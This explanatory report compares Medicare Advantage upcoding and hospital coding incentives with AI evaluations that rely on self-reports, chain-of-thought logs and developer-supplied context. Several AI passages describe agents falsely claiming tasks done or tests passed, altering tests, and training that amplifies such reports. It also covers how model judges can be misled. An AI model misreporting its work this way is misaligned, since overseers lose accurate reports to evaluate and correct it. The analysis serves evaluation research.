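# Evaluations that rely on data from the party being evaluated: evidence from health insurers, hospitals and AI

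## How recorded diagnoses set payments, and how AI evaluations use what they are given

Most evaluations have three parts: a true state, such as how ill a patient is or how an AI model behaves; a record of that state, such as a list of diagnoses or a log of the model's actions; and a score, computed from the record and used to decide on payment, penalties, approval or release. In some evaluations, the evaluated party (the insurer, hospital, model or company) also writes the record or chooses which parts of it to hand over. It can then get a better score by improving the true state or by changing the record, and the score alone does not show which happened.

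American health insurers and hospitals have been evaluated for decades using data they supply themselves. Published formulas convert their scores into dollars, so the effect of a changed record is unusually easy to trace. Evaluations of AI models are much newer and less standardised, but many also depend on text the model wrote or facts its developer supplied.

### Payments to private Medicare plans

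Medicare is the US government's health insurance program, mainly for people aged 65 and over. Members can stay in traditional Medicare, where the government pays doctors and hospitals directly, or join a private plan under Medicare Advantage (MA). The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which reports to Congress, says in its yearly status report, *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), that 55 percent of eligible members were in a private plan in 2025. The commission projects that Medicare will pay these plans $615 billion in 2026.

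A plan receives a fixed sum for each member, whatever care the member goes on to use:

payment = base rate × risk score

The base rate starts from the plan's bid, its own estimate of the cost of covering a person of average health. The law sets a ceiling for each county. Almost all plans bid below it, and those that do also receive part of the difference, mostly to fund extra benefits. The risk score then raises or lowers the payment according to how the member's expected costs compare with those of the average person in traditional Medicare. Without an adjustment like this, plans would make the most money by enrolling healthy people and avoiding sick ones.

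The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, calculates each member's risk score by adding up several amounts. The first is for age, sex and a few other characteristics, which CMS tracks itself. The rest are for certain diagnoses, which CMS gets from the records of visits and hospital stays that the plan submits. CMS sorts these diagnoses into groups with similar treatment costs, called hierarchical condition categories. When several categories cover different severities of one disease, only the most severe counts. If a member has codes for two stages of chronic kidney disease, for example, the score includes only the amount for the worse stage.

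Diagnoses recorded in one year set the next year's payments, so a chronic illness that nobody recorded in 2025 adds nothing to the 2026 payment, even if the patient has had it for a decade. To count, a diagnosis must come from a hospital stay, an outpatient hospital visit or a face-to-face visit (video calls qualify), and the patient's medical record must support it. CMS checks for that support only through audits, which have been limited so far.

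MedPAC gives the example of an 80-year-old man in 2022 who does not qualify for Medicaid, the program for people on low incomes. His plan receives $6,726 a year based on his age and sex. A diagnosis of diabetes without complications adds $1,284, bringing the total to $8,010. If the plan also submits a diagnosis of vascular disease, the payment rises by $3,620, or 45 percent, to $11,630. He may have had the disease all along, but the plan receives the extra money only if it submits the code, and receives it whether or not it spends anything on treating the disease.

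CMS has since narrowed the vascular disease category, so the 2022 amounts are out of date. *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, gives a current example of a 73-year-old man with diabetes and heart failure, in a plan that receives $12,000 for an average member. The values for his age, sex and illnesses add up to a score of 1.034. CMS divides that by 1.067 to keep the average score at 1 from year to year, then takes off 5.9 percent, the minimum correction the law requires for heavier coding by private plans. His final score is 0.912, so the plan receives $10,943 for him. If the insurer then searches his medical records and finds that he also meets the definition of morbid obesity, his final score rises to 1.076 and the payment to $12,911.

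That search is a chart review, one of two ways an insurer can add to the diagnoses on doctors' claims. The other is the health risk assessment, a questionnaire that can reveal conditions. According to KFF, a condition found through an assessment can count towards payment even if nobody treated it during the year.

A true diagnosis can still lead to overpayment because of how CMS sets payment amounts. CMS estimates them from claims in traditional Medicare, where doctors' pay depends mostly on the procedures they perform, so they have little reason to list every illness. Suppose many people in traditional Medicare have vascular disease that isn't recorded on their claims. Their treatment still costs money, and the statistical model attributes that cost to factors that are recorded, such as age, sex and other diagnoses. The amounts for those factors then come out too high, because each includes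 a little of the cost of unrecorded disease. A plan that records its members' illnesses thoroughly collects these inflated amounts plus the separate amount for vascular disease. MedPAC concludes that heavier coding pushes payments above their intended level, whatever the reason for the heavier coding.

### Payments to hospitals

Traditional Medicare pays most hospitals one sum per stay, which also depends on recorded diagnoses. MedPAC's *Hospital Acute Inpatient Services Payment System* (2025) explains that Medicare assigns each stay to a diagnosis-related group based on the principal diagnosis (the main problem that required the stay), up to 24 secondary diagnoses, and any procedures. Each group has a weight that reflects how costly its patients are relative to the average. The payment is a base rate times that weight, adjusted for local wages and other factors. The operating base rate for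 fiscal 2026 is $6,753. Medicare splits most of the 346 basic groups into two or three, depending on whether the patient had a complication or a second illness and how serious it was, for a total of 772 groups. One more secondary diagnosis on the hospital's claim can therefore move the same patient, after the same operation, into a group with a higher weight. An increase of 0.5 in the weight would add about $3,400 before the other adjustments.

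Since October 2012 Medicare has also cut payments to hospitals whose patients come back too often. CMS's *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* defines a readmission as an unplanned return to any acute care hospital within 30 days of discharge, for any diagnosis. The program covers patients whose first stay was for a heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, coronary bypass surgery, or a planned hip or knee replacement. For each of these, CMS divides a predicted number of readmissions, which reflects the hospital's own results, by the number expected at an average hospital with similar patients. It then compares the hospital with others that treat a similar share of low-income patients. The largest possible cut is 3 percent of base payments, and it applies to every traditional Medicare stay in the year, including stays for other conditions. HFMA's *FY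 2027 IPPS LTCH PPS Final Rule Summary* (2026), from an association of hospital finance managers, gives the official estimate that 2,358 of 2,832 eligible hospitals will be penalized in fiscal 2027, with penalties amounting to 0.48 percent of those hospitals' payments.

The hospital's own records affect this penalty in two ways. First, CMS calculates the expected number of readmissions from each patient's risk factors, including other illnesses, so recording more diagnoses raises that number and lowers the ratio even if just as many patients return. Second, a returning patient does not count as a readmission if the hospital keeps them overnight for observation and bills the stay as outpatient care, although the care may closely resemble a short admission.

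### How evaluators test an AI model

The models discussed here are language models, which are programs that produce text in response to text. The simplest test is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a way of marking the answers. For a mathematics problem, a program compares the model's final answer with the key. For a programming task, it runs the model's code against a set of tests. The score is the share of correct answers. Favourable self-description by the model has little effect on the score because only the answer counts, but whoever runs the benchmark still chooses the model version, the tools allowed and the number of attempts.

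Other tests give the model tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and a job to finish over many steps. A model set up this way is called an agent. The evaluator keeps a log of each action the agent takes and its result, such as the contents of a web page. The log often includes the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before or between its answers and actions.

Such a log is harder to grade than an arithmetic answer because some tasks leave no result that a program can check, and there are too many logs for people to read them all. Evaluators therefore often use a model judge, a second language model that takes the log as input and returns a grade.

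Developers use results like these, along with other evidence, to argue for a conclusion about risk in safety reports. In a 2025 report, the AI company Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. "Sabotage" here means actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

An outside evaluator may then examine the argument. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) did so in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), using drafts that Anthropic shared with and without the public version's redactions. METR (2026) later reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and again received an unredacted copy, along with other materials. This access lets a reviewer judge whether the redactions hide anything important, but it is much less useful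 for discovering tests that the company ran and left out of both versions.

### Three inputs that come from the evaluated party

An input is any record, label, text or setting that an evaluation uses to reach its score. Three kinds matter most here because they come from the model or its developer.

Self-reports are a model's statements about its own conduct, abilities or dispositions. Suppose a coding agent finishes a job and an evaluator asks whether it altered the tests that check its work. If the agent answers "no" and the evaluator counts that as evidence of good conduct without looking at the files, the score depends on a self-report.

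An agent's written reasoning can affect its score if the judge relies on it. An agent asked to cancel a subscription may write that the confirmation page has appeared, and a judge that gives weight to that sentence can mark the task complete whatever the website displayed. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) explains that grading from such logs assumes that the chain of thought reflects both the agent's internal reasoning and the real state of its environment. The second assumption is easier to check, because the log holds the pages that the website returned and a judge can compare the agent's sentence with them. The judge has no similar independent record of the agent's reasons for acting.

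Developer-supplied context covers the scores, documents, settings and assurances that a company gives to an evaluator or the public. A staff survey is one example. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR notes how much of that section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relies on non-public evidence: internal test suites, internal monitoring for signs that AI is speeding up research, and a survey of how staff use the company's models. The public can read the company's summary of the survey results in the report, but not the answers.

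The parties that supply these inputs gain different things from them. An insurer gains money from a diagnosis code, and a developer may gain customers or permission to release a product. If a model's training rewards high grades, the training will tend to reinforce whatever text receives them, whether or not the text is accurate.

### Four explanations of an inflated record

Health economists use "upcoding" to mean recording more diagnoses, or more serious ones, than the same patient would otherwise receive. The term covers both honest thoroughness and fraud, and much of the argument over private Medicare plans is about how much of each there is. KFF describes higher coding as "not necessarily fraudulent". MedPAC lists both fuller documentation and fraudulent data among the causes, and adds that the available data are often not enough to tell the causes apart. An inflated record can have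 at least four different causes.

One is fuller recording, which adds true entries that a less thorough record would have left out. If the 80-year-old man has vascular disease, the plan that codes it has the more accurate file. Similarly, an AI agent that logs every check it made may get a better grade than one that made the same checks but logged less.

The evaluated party also has discretion: the facts sometimes allow more than one entry, and it picks the favourable one. A patient who returns with chest pain and stays one night may qualify as either an admission or an observation stay, and only the admission counts towards the readmission penalty. A developer that runs a benchmark five times can publish the best score or the average, and either is true if the developer labels it correctly.

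False recording means entering something the facts do not support. The inspector general of the US health department audited diagnoses of acute stroke that appeared on one doctor's record but on no hospital record, which is unusual for an emergency. According to MedPAC, 96 percent were wrong, and the correct code was generally "history of stroke", which does not increase the payment. The auditors chose a type of code that looked suspicious, so the figure cannot be applied to diagnoses in general. An unsupported code also does not prove intent, since a clinic can keep copying an old stroke diagnosis forward out of habit. The AI equivalent would be an agent that reports that tests passed when it never ran them.

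Finally, the form or the rule may have changed. Between 2014 and 2016, CMS phased in a risk formula that left out some of the diagnoses that private plans coded more often than traditional Medicare did. MedPAC estimated that this narrowed the gap in risk scores by about 2.5 percentage points, and it would have done so even if doctors' notes had stayed the same. Conversely, a claim form with more lines for secondary diagnoses will make patients look sicker from the day it comes into use. In AI testing, new instructions to the judge can shift scores between two rounds of the same test.

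Checking a code against the patient's chart can expose a false entry, but it will not flag fuller recording or a favourable choice between two defensible entries. Comparing similar people in private plans and traditional Medicare captures the combined effect of all three, but not how much each contributes. A before-and-after comparison can mislead if the form or the formula changed in between, unless the researcher can find a group that the change did not affect.

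## What economic theory predicts when the reporter gains from the report

Economists have studied these evaluations with simple mathematical models. The models leave out most of the complications of Medicare or AI testing, but they show when a reported number stops being reliable and what an evaluator can do about it.

### A model of an inflated report

Let θ be the number a party would report if it gained nothing from the report, such as the average risk score of a plan's members under ordinary record-keeping. The party actually reports

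r = θ + m

where m is the inflation it adds. Each reported point earns the party b dollars. Inflation costs it c × m²/2, so each further point costs more than the one before. An insurer would start with the charts where missing diagnoses are easy to find, then move on to charts that take longer to search or to codes that an auditor might reject. The number c measures how hard all this is for a particular party. More inflation pays as long as the reward for another point, b, exceeds its extra cost, c × m. The party therefore stops at

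m* = b/c

Inflation rises with the reward and falls with the difficulty. It doesn't depend on θ, so a plan with very sick members inflates as much as a plan with healthy ones. The model also doesn't distinguish true entries from false ones. If the added diagnoses are accurate, c mostly reflects the wages of the people who search the charts, but it also includes the risk of getting caught if they are false.

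Suppose Plan A's members have a true score of 10 and Plan B's have 12. Plan A owns good chart-search software, so its c is 1, while Plan B's is 4. With b at 4, Plan A adds four points and reports 14, and Plan B adds one and reports 13. The plan with the healthier members looks as if it has the sicker ones. If both plans had a c of 2, they would report 12 and 14, with the order and the gap both correct, and the evaluator could subtract two points from each.

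A uniform correction works less well when c differs between plans. In the first case, average inflation is 2.5 points. Subtracting that from both reports leaves Plan A at 11.5, which is 1.5 points too high, and Plan B at 10.5, which is 1.5 too low. The 5.9 percent that Medicare takes off every private plan's risk scores has the same weakness, because plans that code lightly lose the same share as plans that code heavily. Cutting the reward b to 2, by contrast, restores the right order, with Plan A reporting 12 and Plan B 12.5.

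### Why manipulable data deserve less weight

*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) analyses a more general version of this problem. In its model, parties differ in their "natural action", which corresponds to θ, and their "gaming ability", which corresponds to 1/c. As the stakes rise, reports reveal more about gaming ability and less about the natural action. Adding readers can raise the stakes and so make a report less informative for the people who already use it. If customers start choosing products by a benchmark score that only researchers used to read, developers have more reason to push the score up, and the researchers may learn less from it.

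The same economists work out how an evaluator should respond in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019). The evaluator multiplies each report by a weight w, adds a constant, and wants the result to be as close as possible to the natural action. The parties know the weight and respond to it:

report = natural action + w × gaming ability

The full model has another factor, set to 1 here, for how easily anyone can manipulate this type of data. In the worked example, natural action and gaming ability vary equally across parties and are unrelated to each other.

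Suppose the evaluator first collects data while nothing depends on the reports. Every report equals the party's natural action, so the best weight to put on reports seems to be 1. Once the evaluator uses that weight, the parties start gaming their reports, and half the variation in reports comes from differences in gaming ability. The average squared error is then 1 in the example's units, which is no better than ignoring the reports and giving every party the average.

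An evaluator who notices this can collect new data and estimate the weight again, which gives 0.5. But a weight of 0.5 leads to less gaming, so the next estimate is 0.8, and the one after that is 0.61. The estimates eventually settle at 0.68, where estimating the weight from new reports gives the weight already in use. The error there is 0.317. Frankel and Kartik prove that a lower weight reduces the error further. In this case, a weight of 0.59 brings it down to 0.289.

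A weight of 0.68 makes the best use of the reports as they stand, so lowering it slightly does very little harm. The lower weight also gives the parties less reason to game their reports, which makes the reports more accurate. Going from 0.68 to 0.59 reduces the error due to uninformative reports from 0.317 to 0.258 and adds only 0.031 from underusing them.

The lower weight is hard to stick to. Data collected under a weight of 0.59 will seem to justify raising it to 0.74, and an evaluator who raises it sets off more gaming. A large evaluator with no rivals can keep the lower weight, but competing evaluators usually can't, since a bank that deliberately underuses credit data will lose out to banks that use it fully. Medicare is in a stronger position than a single company choosing between AI models, because Medicare sets one formula for all private plans, while the company's restraint will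 not change what developers report.

Medicare's formula resembles the evaluator's first attempt, since CMS sets the value of each diagnosis using claims from traditional Medicare, where doctors gain little by listing every illness. The theory suggests giving less weight to the diagnoses that plans can most easily add. Medicare has set the weight of some diagnoses to zero by dropping them from the formula. Frankel and Kartik similarly suggest that credit scores could rely more on the length of a person's credit history and less on how much of their credit they are using now, if the history is harder to manipulate.

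The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that parties differ in gaming ability, since otherwise the evaluator could subtract the same inflation from everyone. The second is that the evaluator cares little about gaming ability for its own sake. In the worked example, once gaming ability makes up more than about 38 percent of what the evaluator wants to measure, the evaluator should give reports more weight instead of less.

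A Brazilian exam shows that this exception matters. Reyes, Riehl and Xu (2024), in *Stakes and Signals*, studied a national test that began as a measure of school quality and became the entrance exam for the country's federal universities. The universities adopted it at different times, so similar students took the same test with low or high stakes. When the stakes rose, the gap in scores between private and public school students grew by about 10 percent, which fits with richer students paying for test preparation. Yet the scores also better predicted who would stay in college and graduate, with correlations rising by roughly 10 to 30 percent. Private school students had improved across a broad range of skills, including many useful at university.

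Whether higher stakes spoil a measure depends on what people do to raise their scores. Medicare can learn little about what members' care will cost from a plan's skill at finding billable diagnoses. An AI model's higher score reflects a useful skill if practice on test-like problems has made it better at programming, but not if the model has become better at describing unfinished work as finished.

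### Effort moves to what earns the reward

Rewarding one measured result can also change how people do the work. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while critics expect them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. In the paper's model, a worker divides attention between tasks, and giving more to one makes it harder to attend to the others. A larger reward for the measured task therefore draws effort away from the rest.

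Their most extreme case is a contractor who renovates a house. The owner can measure whether the job finishes on time but not how much care went into it, and a job done with no care is worth nothing. The contractor will do a certain amount of work for a fixed fee and doesn't mind how it is split between care and speed, so the owner can ask for some of each. Even the smallest bonus for speed would move all the effort to speed, so the owner does best to pay only the fixed fee. The result assumes that one kind of effort substitutes perfectly for the other, so real workers are unlikely to switch so completely, but some shift toward the rewarded task is plausible.

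A Medicare plan faces a milder version of this choice when it decides whether its nurses should search old charts or visit patients with heart failure. The visits may prevent hospital stays, and the plan keeps the savings. But only the chart searches add diagnoses that the patients' doctors missed, so a higher payment per diagnosis gives the plan a reason to move nurses from visits to charts. Patients could lose visits even if every added diagnosis were accurate.

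Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest dividing the work so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. The employer can then pay the first person by results without distorting the second person's work.

### What audits recover

Evaluators can also check reports, though checking costs money. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considers a firm whose earnings an investor can see only if the firm pays for an audit. The firm would like to claim low earnings so that it can pay the investor less. If audits can't be random, the best contract sets a fixed payment and requires an audit only when the firm says it cannot pay in full. Audits then cover only the reports that would benefit the firm, and the equivalent in Medicare would be reports of serious illness.

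Townsend then shows that auditing a random selection of the low reports, rather than all of them, saves money and can still keep the firm honest if it loses enough when an audit exposes a lie. The more the firm would lose, the fewer audits the investor needs. Townsend assumes that an audit always reveals the truth, which is optimistic for a diagnosis that rests on a doctor's judgement.

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treats lawbreaking as an ordinary choice in which people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. That comparison depends on both the chance of conviction and the size of the punishment. If an insurer has a one in 20 chance of being caught claiming a false $100 payment, and cares only about average returns, the repayment and penalty together must reach $2,000 before the false claim stops being profitable.

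In a hypothetical example, a plan with 50,000 members receives $10 million in false payments, spread evenly among them. Medicare audits 5 percent of contracts at random and samples 201 members from each, the most that CMS takes under its published method. The auditors find every false code in the sample, but the plan repays only the false payments it received for those 201 members.

The sample contains 0.4 percent of the members and so $40,200 of the false payments. The plan has a 5 percent chance of being audited, so its expected repayment is $2,010 out of $10 million in false payments, or about 2 cents per $100. Extrapolating the sample's error rate to the whole plan raises the expected repayment to $5 per $100.

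| Contracts audited | Repayment covers | Expected repayment per $100 of false payment | Multiple of that repayment needed to remove the expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | Sampled members only | $0.02 | 4,975 |
| All | Sampled members only | $0.40 | 249 |
| 5 percent | Whole plan, by extrapolation | $5 | 20 |
| All | Whole plan, by extrapolation | $100 | 1 |

Extrapolation makes far more difference here than auditing every contract. Medicare long did little of either. For payment years 2011 to 2013, for example, CMS targeted only 30 contracts a year for audits.

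In the inflation model, if a plan expects to return a share q of any false payment, its reward per point falls from b to b × (1 − q), and false inflation falls in the same proportion. The weakest audit in the table reduces false inflation by 0.02 percent, and auditing 5 percent of contracts with extrapolation reduces it by 5 percent. Auditing every contract with extrapolation removes the gain completely, but the plan loses nothing beyond the false payments it returns. If the auditors miss one false code in ten, the plan keeps $10 of every $100 in false payments, and cheating is profitable again unless there is a penalty on top of the repayment.

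For accurate diagnoses, q is zero under all of these audits, so an evaluator worried about fuller recording has to change the weights or the data source instead.

### Training can inflate reports without any intent

The weighting result doesn't require a payment, so it can apply to an AI model even though the model, unlike an insurer, receives no money. Frankel and Kartik describe several motives that would make reports rise with the weight an evaluator gives them, and add that one can also just assume reports respond this way. Training can produce this response in an AI model.

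In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a model produces many answers, a grader scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. For example, a coding agent might write "done" after 10 percent of its failures and admit the rest. The grader reads only this final message and gives "done" the higher score. If each round of training doubles the odds of the higher-scoring message, the share of failures reported as "done" rises to 18 percent, then 31, 47, 64 and, after five rounds, 78 percent. This increase doesn't depend on the agent wanting a high score or understanding that the message is false.

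Selection by training differs from a financial incentive in some practical ways. An insurer can read a new payment formula and plan its coding before the formula takes effect, but training can only reinforce what the model already does at least occasionally. A kind of false report that never appears in training therefore gets no direct reinforcement, even if it would have scored well. An insurer may also code more carefully this year because it expects an audit next year, whereas a model trained with a careless grader will tend to keep its habits when a careful evaluator tests it later. The evaluator's score will not change those habits unless someone uses it in further training.

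The distinction is not absolute, because a capable model might work out from its instructions what a grader will reward and write its report accordingly. It could then respond to a rule that was not part of its training.

Developers do gain from good reports, so they fit the economic models more directly. They can also select for flattering reports without training on them. A company that tests 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the most reassuring self-reports will tend to favour versions that overstate their good conduct. If two companies train with different graders, their models may differ in how much they inflate their self-reports, as Plans A and B did. Differences between the models' self-reports would then partly reflect how lenient each grader was.

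### When evidence from one setting should carry to another

The theory gives some reason to expect that findings about insurers will also apply to an AI evaluation, or that findings from one AI evaluation will apply to another, if both settings meet these conditions:

- The evaluated party, or the process that trains it, can change the input without changing the true state.
- A more favourable input brings a reward, which may be money, permission to release a product, or a grade that training acts on.
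- Changing the input is cheaper than improving the true state.
- The evaluator seldom compares the input with a record from an independent source.

These conditions are enough to predict that parties will inflate their reports on average. Theory predicts that rankings will also be wrong only if some parties can inflate more easily than others.

The coding agent above meets all four conditions. A one-off interview with a finished model does not meet them all if nobody uses the answers to train the model or to decide on its release, although its answers may still reflect habits learned in earlier training. An answer key protects the marking of a mathematics benchmark from manipulation, but the developer can still choose which run to publish.

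Even when all the conditions hold, the theory predicts only that reports will be inflated, not by how much. The amount of inflation depends on b and c, and we can't estimate how often an AI agent will misreport its work from a coder's wages and Medicare's price for a diagnosis.

Evidence about some remedies also carries over to AI better than evidence about others. Replacing a self-written record with an independent one should help in any of these settings, because the evaluated party can no longer raise its score by rewriting the record. A fine works only on a party that anticipates it, so evidence that fines deter insurers is relevant to AI developers, but it applies to a model only if its training included a comparable penalty or the model takes the threat into account when it writes.

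## Insurers: studies of inflated diagnoses in Medicare Advantage

Suppose the members of a private Medicare plan have an average risk score of 1.1, while people in traditional Medicare in the same county average 1.0. The plan may have attracted sicker people, in which case the extra payment covers real costs. Or it may record more diagnoses for the same people, in which case Medicare is paying about 10 percent more than it intended. A plan could also average 1.0 because it enrols unusually healthy people but records more diagnoses for them than traditional Medicare would.

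To separate the two, researchers need to know what score each member would have had in traditional Medicare. Nobody can observe this directly, because a person has only one kind of coverage at a time.

### Comparing counties as private plans grew

Geruso and Layton (2015), in *Upcoding*, avoided the problem by studying whole counties. When people switch from traditional Medicare to a private plan, the health of the county's population doesn't change. The average risk score across everyone in the county should therefore change only if private plans give those people different scores.

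In a county with 1,000 people on Medicare and an average score of 1.0, suppose 100 switch to private plans. If the plans code exactly as traditional Medicare does, the county's average stays at 1.0, even if the 100 are the healthiest people there. If the plans raise each switcher's score by 0.064, the county's average rises by 0.0064. In general,

county average = average under traditional coding + (coding difference × MA share)

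The coding difference is therefore the amount by which the county's average would rise if the MA share went from zero to 100 percent.

Geruso and Layton used data on 3,128 counties from 2006 to 2011. In 2006 Medicare introduced a drug benefit that only private insurers could provide and that they could combine with an MA plan. MA's national share doubled between 2005 and 2011, and it grew much faster in some counties than in others. The economists compared each county with itself over time, after removing changes common to the whole country. Their method works if the health of a county's population did not happen to worsen in the years when MA was growing there.

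Medicare's payment rules make that assumption testable. If someone switched to a private plan in January 2008, their score that year was based on 2007 diagnoses from traditional Medicare, and the new plan's coding first affected their score in 2009. People who joined MA at 65 could wait up to two years for a score based on diagnoses. Coding should therefore raise a county's average score only after a delay, whereas a decline in health that coincided with MA growth could raise it in the same year.

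An increase in the MA share had almost no effect on a county's average risk score in the same year. One year later, each 10-point increase had raised the average by 0.64 percent, which implies that private plans gave people scores 6.4 percent higher than traditional Medicare would have. Allowing for a second year of delay raised the estimated difference to 8.7 percent. Death rates among people over 65, cancer rates from a registry that does not rely on insurers, and the part of the risk score based on age and sex did not change with the MA share. Illness could explain a 6.4 percent increase in a county's average score only if 39 percent of its Medicare population had developed diabetes.

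A weakness of the county method is that many doctors treat both MA and traditional Medicare patients. If the growth of private plans leads these doctors to record more diagnoses for everyone, the county's average rises by more than the difference between MA and traditional Medicare would explain, and the 6.4 percent estimate is too high.

### Following people as they turned 65

Geruso and Layton checked for this using Massachusetts insurance claims from 2010 to 2013, which let them follow people from their previous insurance into Medicare. Of these people, 10,337 joined private Medicare plans. Another 34,901 chose traditional Medicare and bought a Medigap policy, private insurance that covers part of the patient's share of the bills. Medigap claims list the same diagnoses as traditional Medicare's claims, so the economists could calculate both groups' scores with the same formula.

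Before Medicare, the people who would later join MA had scores about 11 percent lower than those who would join traditional Medicare, and this gap was stable. After they joined, their scores rose by an average of 4.7 to 5.8 percent more than those of the traditional group over the whole period. After three years, this extra increase had reached about 10 percent.

MA's share in Massachusetts had barely changed in the years just before, so any effect on how doctors coded their traditional patients had probably already happened. The similar result suggests that changes in doctors' coding habits had not greatly inflated the county estimate. But the sample covered only one state and people in their mid to late sixties, and it included only those traditional members who had bought extra insurance. It also left out diagnoses added by chart reviews, which never appear on claims. One large insurer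 suggested to the economists that these make up about 20 percent of all diagnoses submitted to Medicare.

The Massachusetts records give some idea of how the extra diagnoses arose. People who joined MA became more likely to see a doctor at least once in a six-month period, which gave doctors more chances to record their illnesses. But the gap in scores also appeared when the economists looked only at periods when people received some care, so more frequent contact with doctors explains only part of the gap.

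### Some plans code much more heavily than others

The abstract of *Upcoding* reports that scores were 6 to 16 percent higher in Medicare Advantage than in traditional Medicare, depending on the kind of plan. They were about 10 percent higher in health maintenance organisations (HMOs), which generally limit members to a network of doctors, and about 7 percent higher in preferred provider organisations, which have looser networks. Scores were about 16 percent higher in plans owned by health care providers, such as doctors' groups or hospitals, and 6 percent higher in plans that providers didn't own.

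Geruso and Layton think ownership matters because an insurer depends on doctors to make diagnoses, and an insurer with no other tie to a doctor must give the doctor a reason to code thoroughly. Insurers and medical groups told the economists that closely integrated plans often pay doctors partly according to their patients' risk scores, and that a group's leaders may press doctors whose patients have low scores to raise them. The economists caution that provider-owned plans may have higher scores for other reasons. They did not study insurers that buy medical practices, which would have a similar opportunity to influence coding. They found no significant difference between for-profit and non-profit plans, and no sign that coding was heavier where more doctors used electronic records.

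Later studies estimated the difference for individual insurers. Curto, Politzer and colleagues (2025), in *Coding intensity variation in Medicare Advantage*, used death rates to adjust for differences in health between plans' members. Insurers don't control death records, so a plan whose members have high risk scores but die no more often than other plans' members probably codes heavily. Using 2014 data, the researchers estimated that MA risk scores were inflated by 8.4 percent on average, with wide variation between insurers and between contracts.

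Kronick and colleagues (2025) studied 697 contracts held by 193 insurers in *Insurer-Level Estimates of Revenue From Differential Coding in Medicare Advantage*. They separated two ways a plan's scores can rise, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Medicare Advantage coding differences drove $33B in extra payments*. The first is persistence, which means that a diagnosis recorded one year is recorded again the next, as is required for the plan to keep receiving payment for it. The second is new diagnoses. Differences in persistence are harder to attribute to health than differences in new diagnoses, because everyone in the comparison already had the diagnosis on record.

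The results, summarised by AJMC (2025), are larger than Geruso and Layton's. In 2021, MA scores were 0.19 higher than they would have been under traditional Medicare's coding, and insurers received $33 billion in extra payments as a result. UnitedHealth Group, the largest MA insurer, received 42 percent of that, or about $14 billion. Its share partly reflects its size, but its scores were also well above the industry average. Close ties between insurers and doctors evidently make heavy coding easier, but Kaiser Permanente's scores were below average even though its insurance plans and doctors work as one system.

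Heavier coding also helps plans attract members, because plans pass on some of the extra money as lower premiums or more benefits. Geruso and Layton used other researchers' estimates of how people respond to prices to calculate that MA would have been 17 to 33 percent smaller if Medicare had removed the whole gain from coding. People may therefore choose a plan for its better dental cover without knowing that heavier coding helped pay for it.

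### Home visits and chart reviews

Arnold Ventures (2026), a philanthropic organisation, cites a MedPAC finding that health risk assessments and chart reviews account for about half of coding intensity. These two sources also explain much of the difference between insurers. The other half of coding intensity comes from diagnoses on ordinary claims, which insurers can influence through their contracts with doctors, lower charges for visits, or lists of a patient's past diagnoses inserted into the notes for the next appointment.

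An assessment often begins with a gap in the insurer's records. For example, a member diagnosed with heart failure last year may not have seen a doctor this year. The insurer can call the member and send a nurse to the home, often through an outside company. The nurse asks about illnesses and medicines and records any qualifying diagnoses. Such a visit could reveal a problem that needs treatment, but Geruso and Layton quote Medicare's concern, expressed in discussing its 2015 payment rules, that home assessments served mainly to collect diagnoses. The people who carried them out were usually outside the plan's network and were not the patients' own doctors.

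The *Medicare Advantage Research Summary* (2025) from CAHPR, a health policy centre at Brown University, reports that assessments reached 44.4 percent of Medicare Advantage members and added as much as $12 billion a year to payments.

A chart review requires no new contact with the patient, and Geruso and Layton point out that the doctor and patient may never learn of the diagnoses it adds. According to KFF, chart reviews raised the payment for about one in six members. Fiedler (2026), an economist at the Brookings Institution, cites an estimate that unlinked reviews alone had raised average MA risk scores by 1.8 percent as of 2021. In early 2026, Medicare proposed to stop counting diagnoses from unlinked reviews.

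Dollar totals for home visits and chart reviews overlap. If a nurse records vascular disease during a home visit and a chart review later finds it in an old hospital note, both totals can include the payment for that diagnosis, although Medicare pays only once. The joint total is therefore smaller than the sum. Banning one practice would also save less than its own total suggests, because the other would still support some of the same diagnoses.

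### MedPAC's demographic method

MedPAC updates its estimate of coding intensity every year. It has to measure the whole program, so it uses a simpler comparison than the studies above. As MedPAC (2023) sets out, the method needs four national averages: the ordinary risk score in MA and in traditional Medicare, and a score for each group that ignores diagnoses. The calculation is

coding intensity = (MA risk score ÷ traditional risk score) ÷ (MA demographic score ÷ traditional demographic score) − 1

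In an invented example, the average risk score is 1.12 in Medicare Advantage and 1.00 in traditional Medicare. Medicare Advantage members are slightly younger, so their average demographic score is 0.98, compared with 1.00 in traditional Medicare. Dividing 1.12 by 0.98 gives about 1.14, so coding intensity is about 14 percent.

In *Medicare Advantage coding intensity during the first year*, the MedPAC analyst Johnson says the demographic adjustment covers age, sex, Medicaid eligibility and whether the person lives in an institution. The method attributes any remaining difference in scores to coding. The estimate is therefore too high if MA members are sicker than traditional Medicare members with the same characteristics, and too low if they are healthier. In the Massachusetts data, people who later chose private plans had lower scores while everyone still had ordinary insurance, which suggests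 the estimate is too low. Those data cover only new members in one state a decade ago, so they do not establish the direction of the error today.

The estimates depend on the method. MedPAC's older approach compared how fast risk scores grew in MA and in traditional Medicare. The original version gave a difference of 10.8 percent for 2021, and a revised version gave 13.2 percent. Projections also change as data come in. MedPAC lowered its estimate for 2025 from 16.4 to 12.5 percent within a year, after newer data showed slower growth in MA scores, according to Georgetown CHIR's *The Game(ing) isn't Over*.

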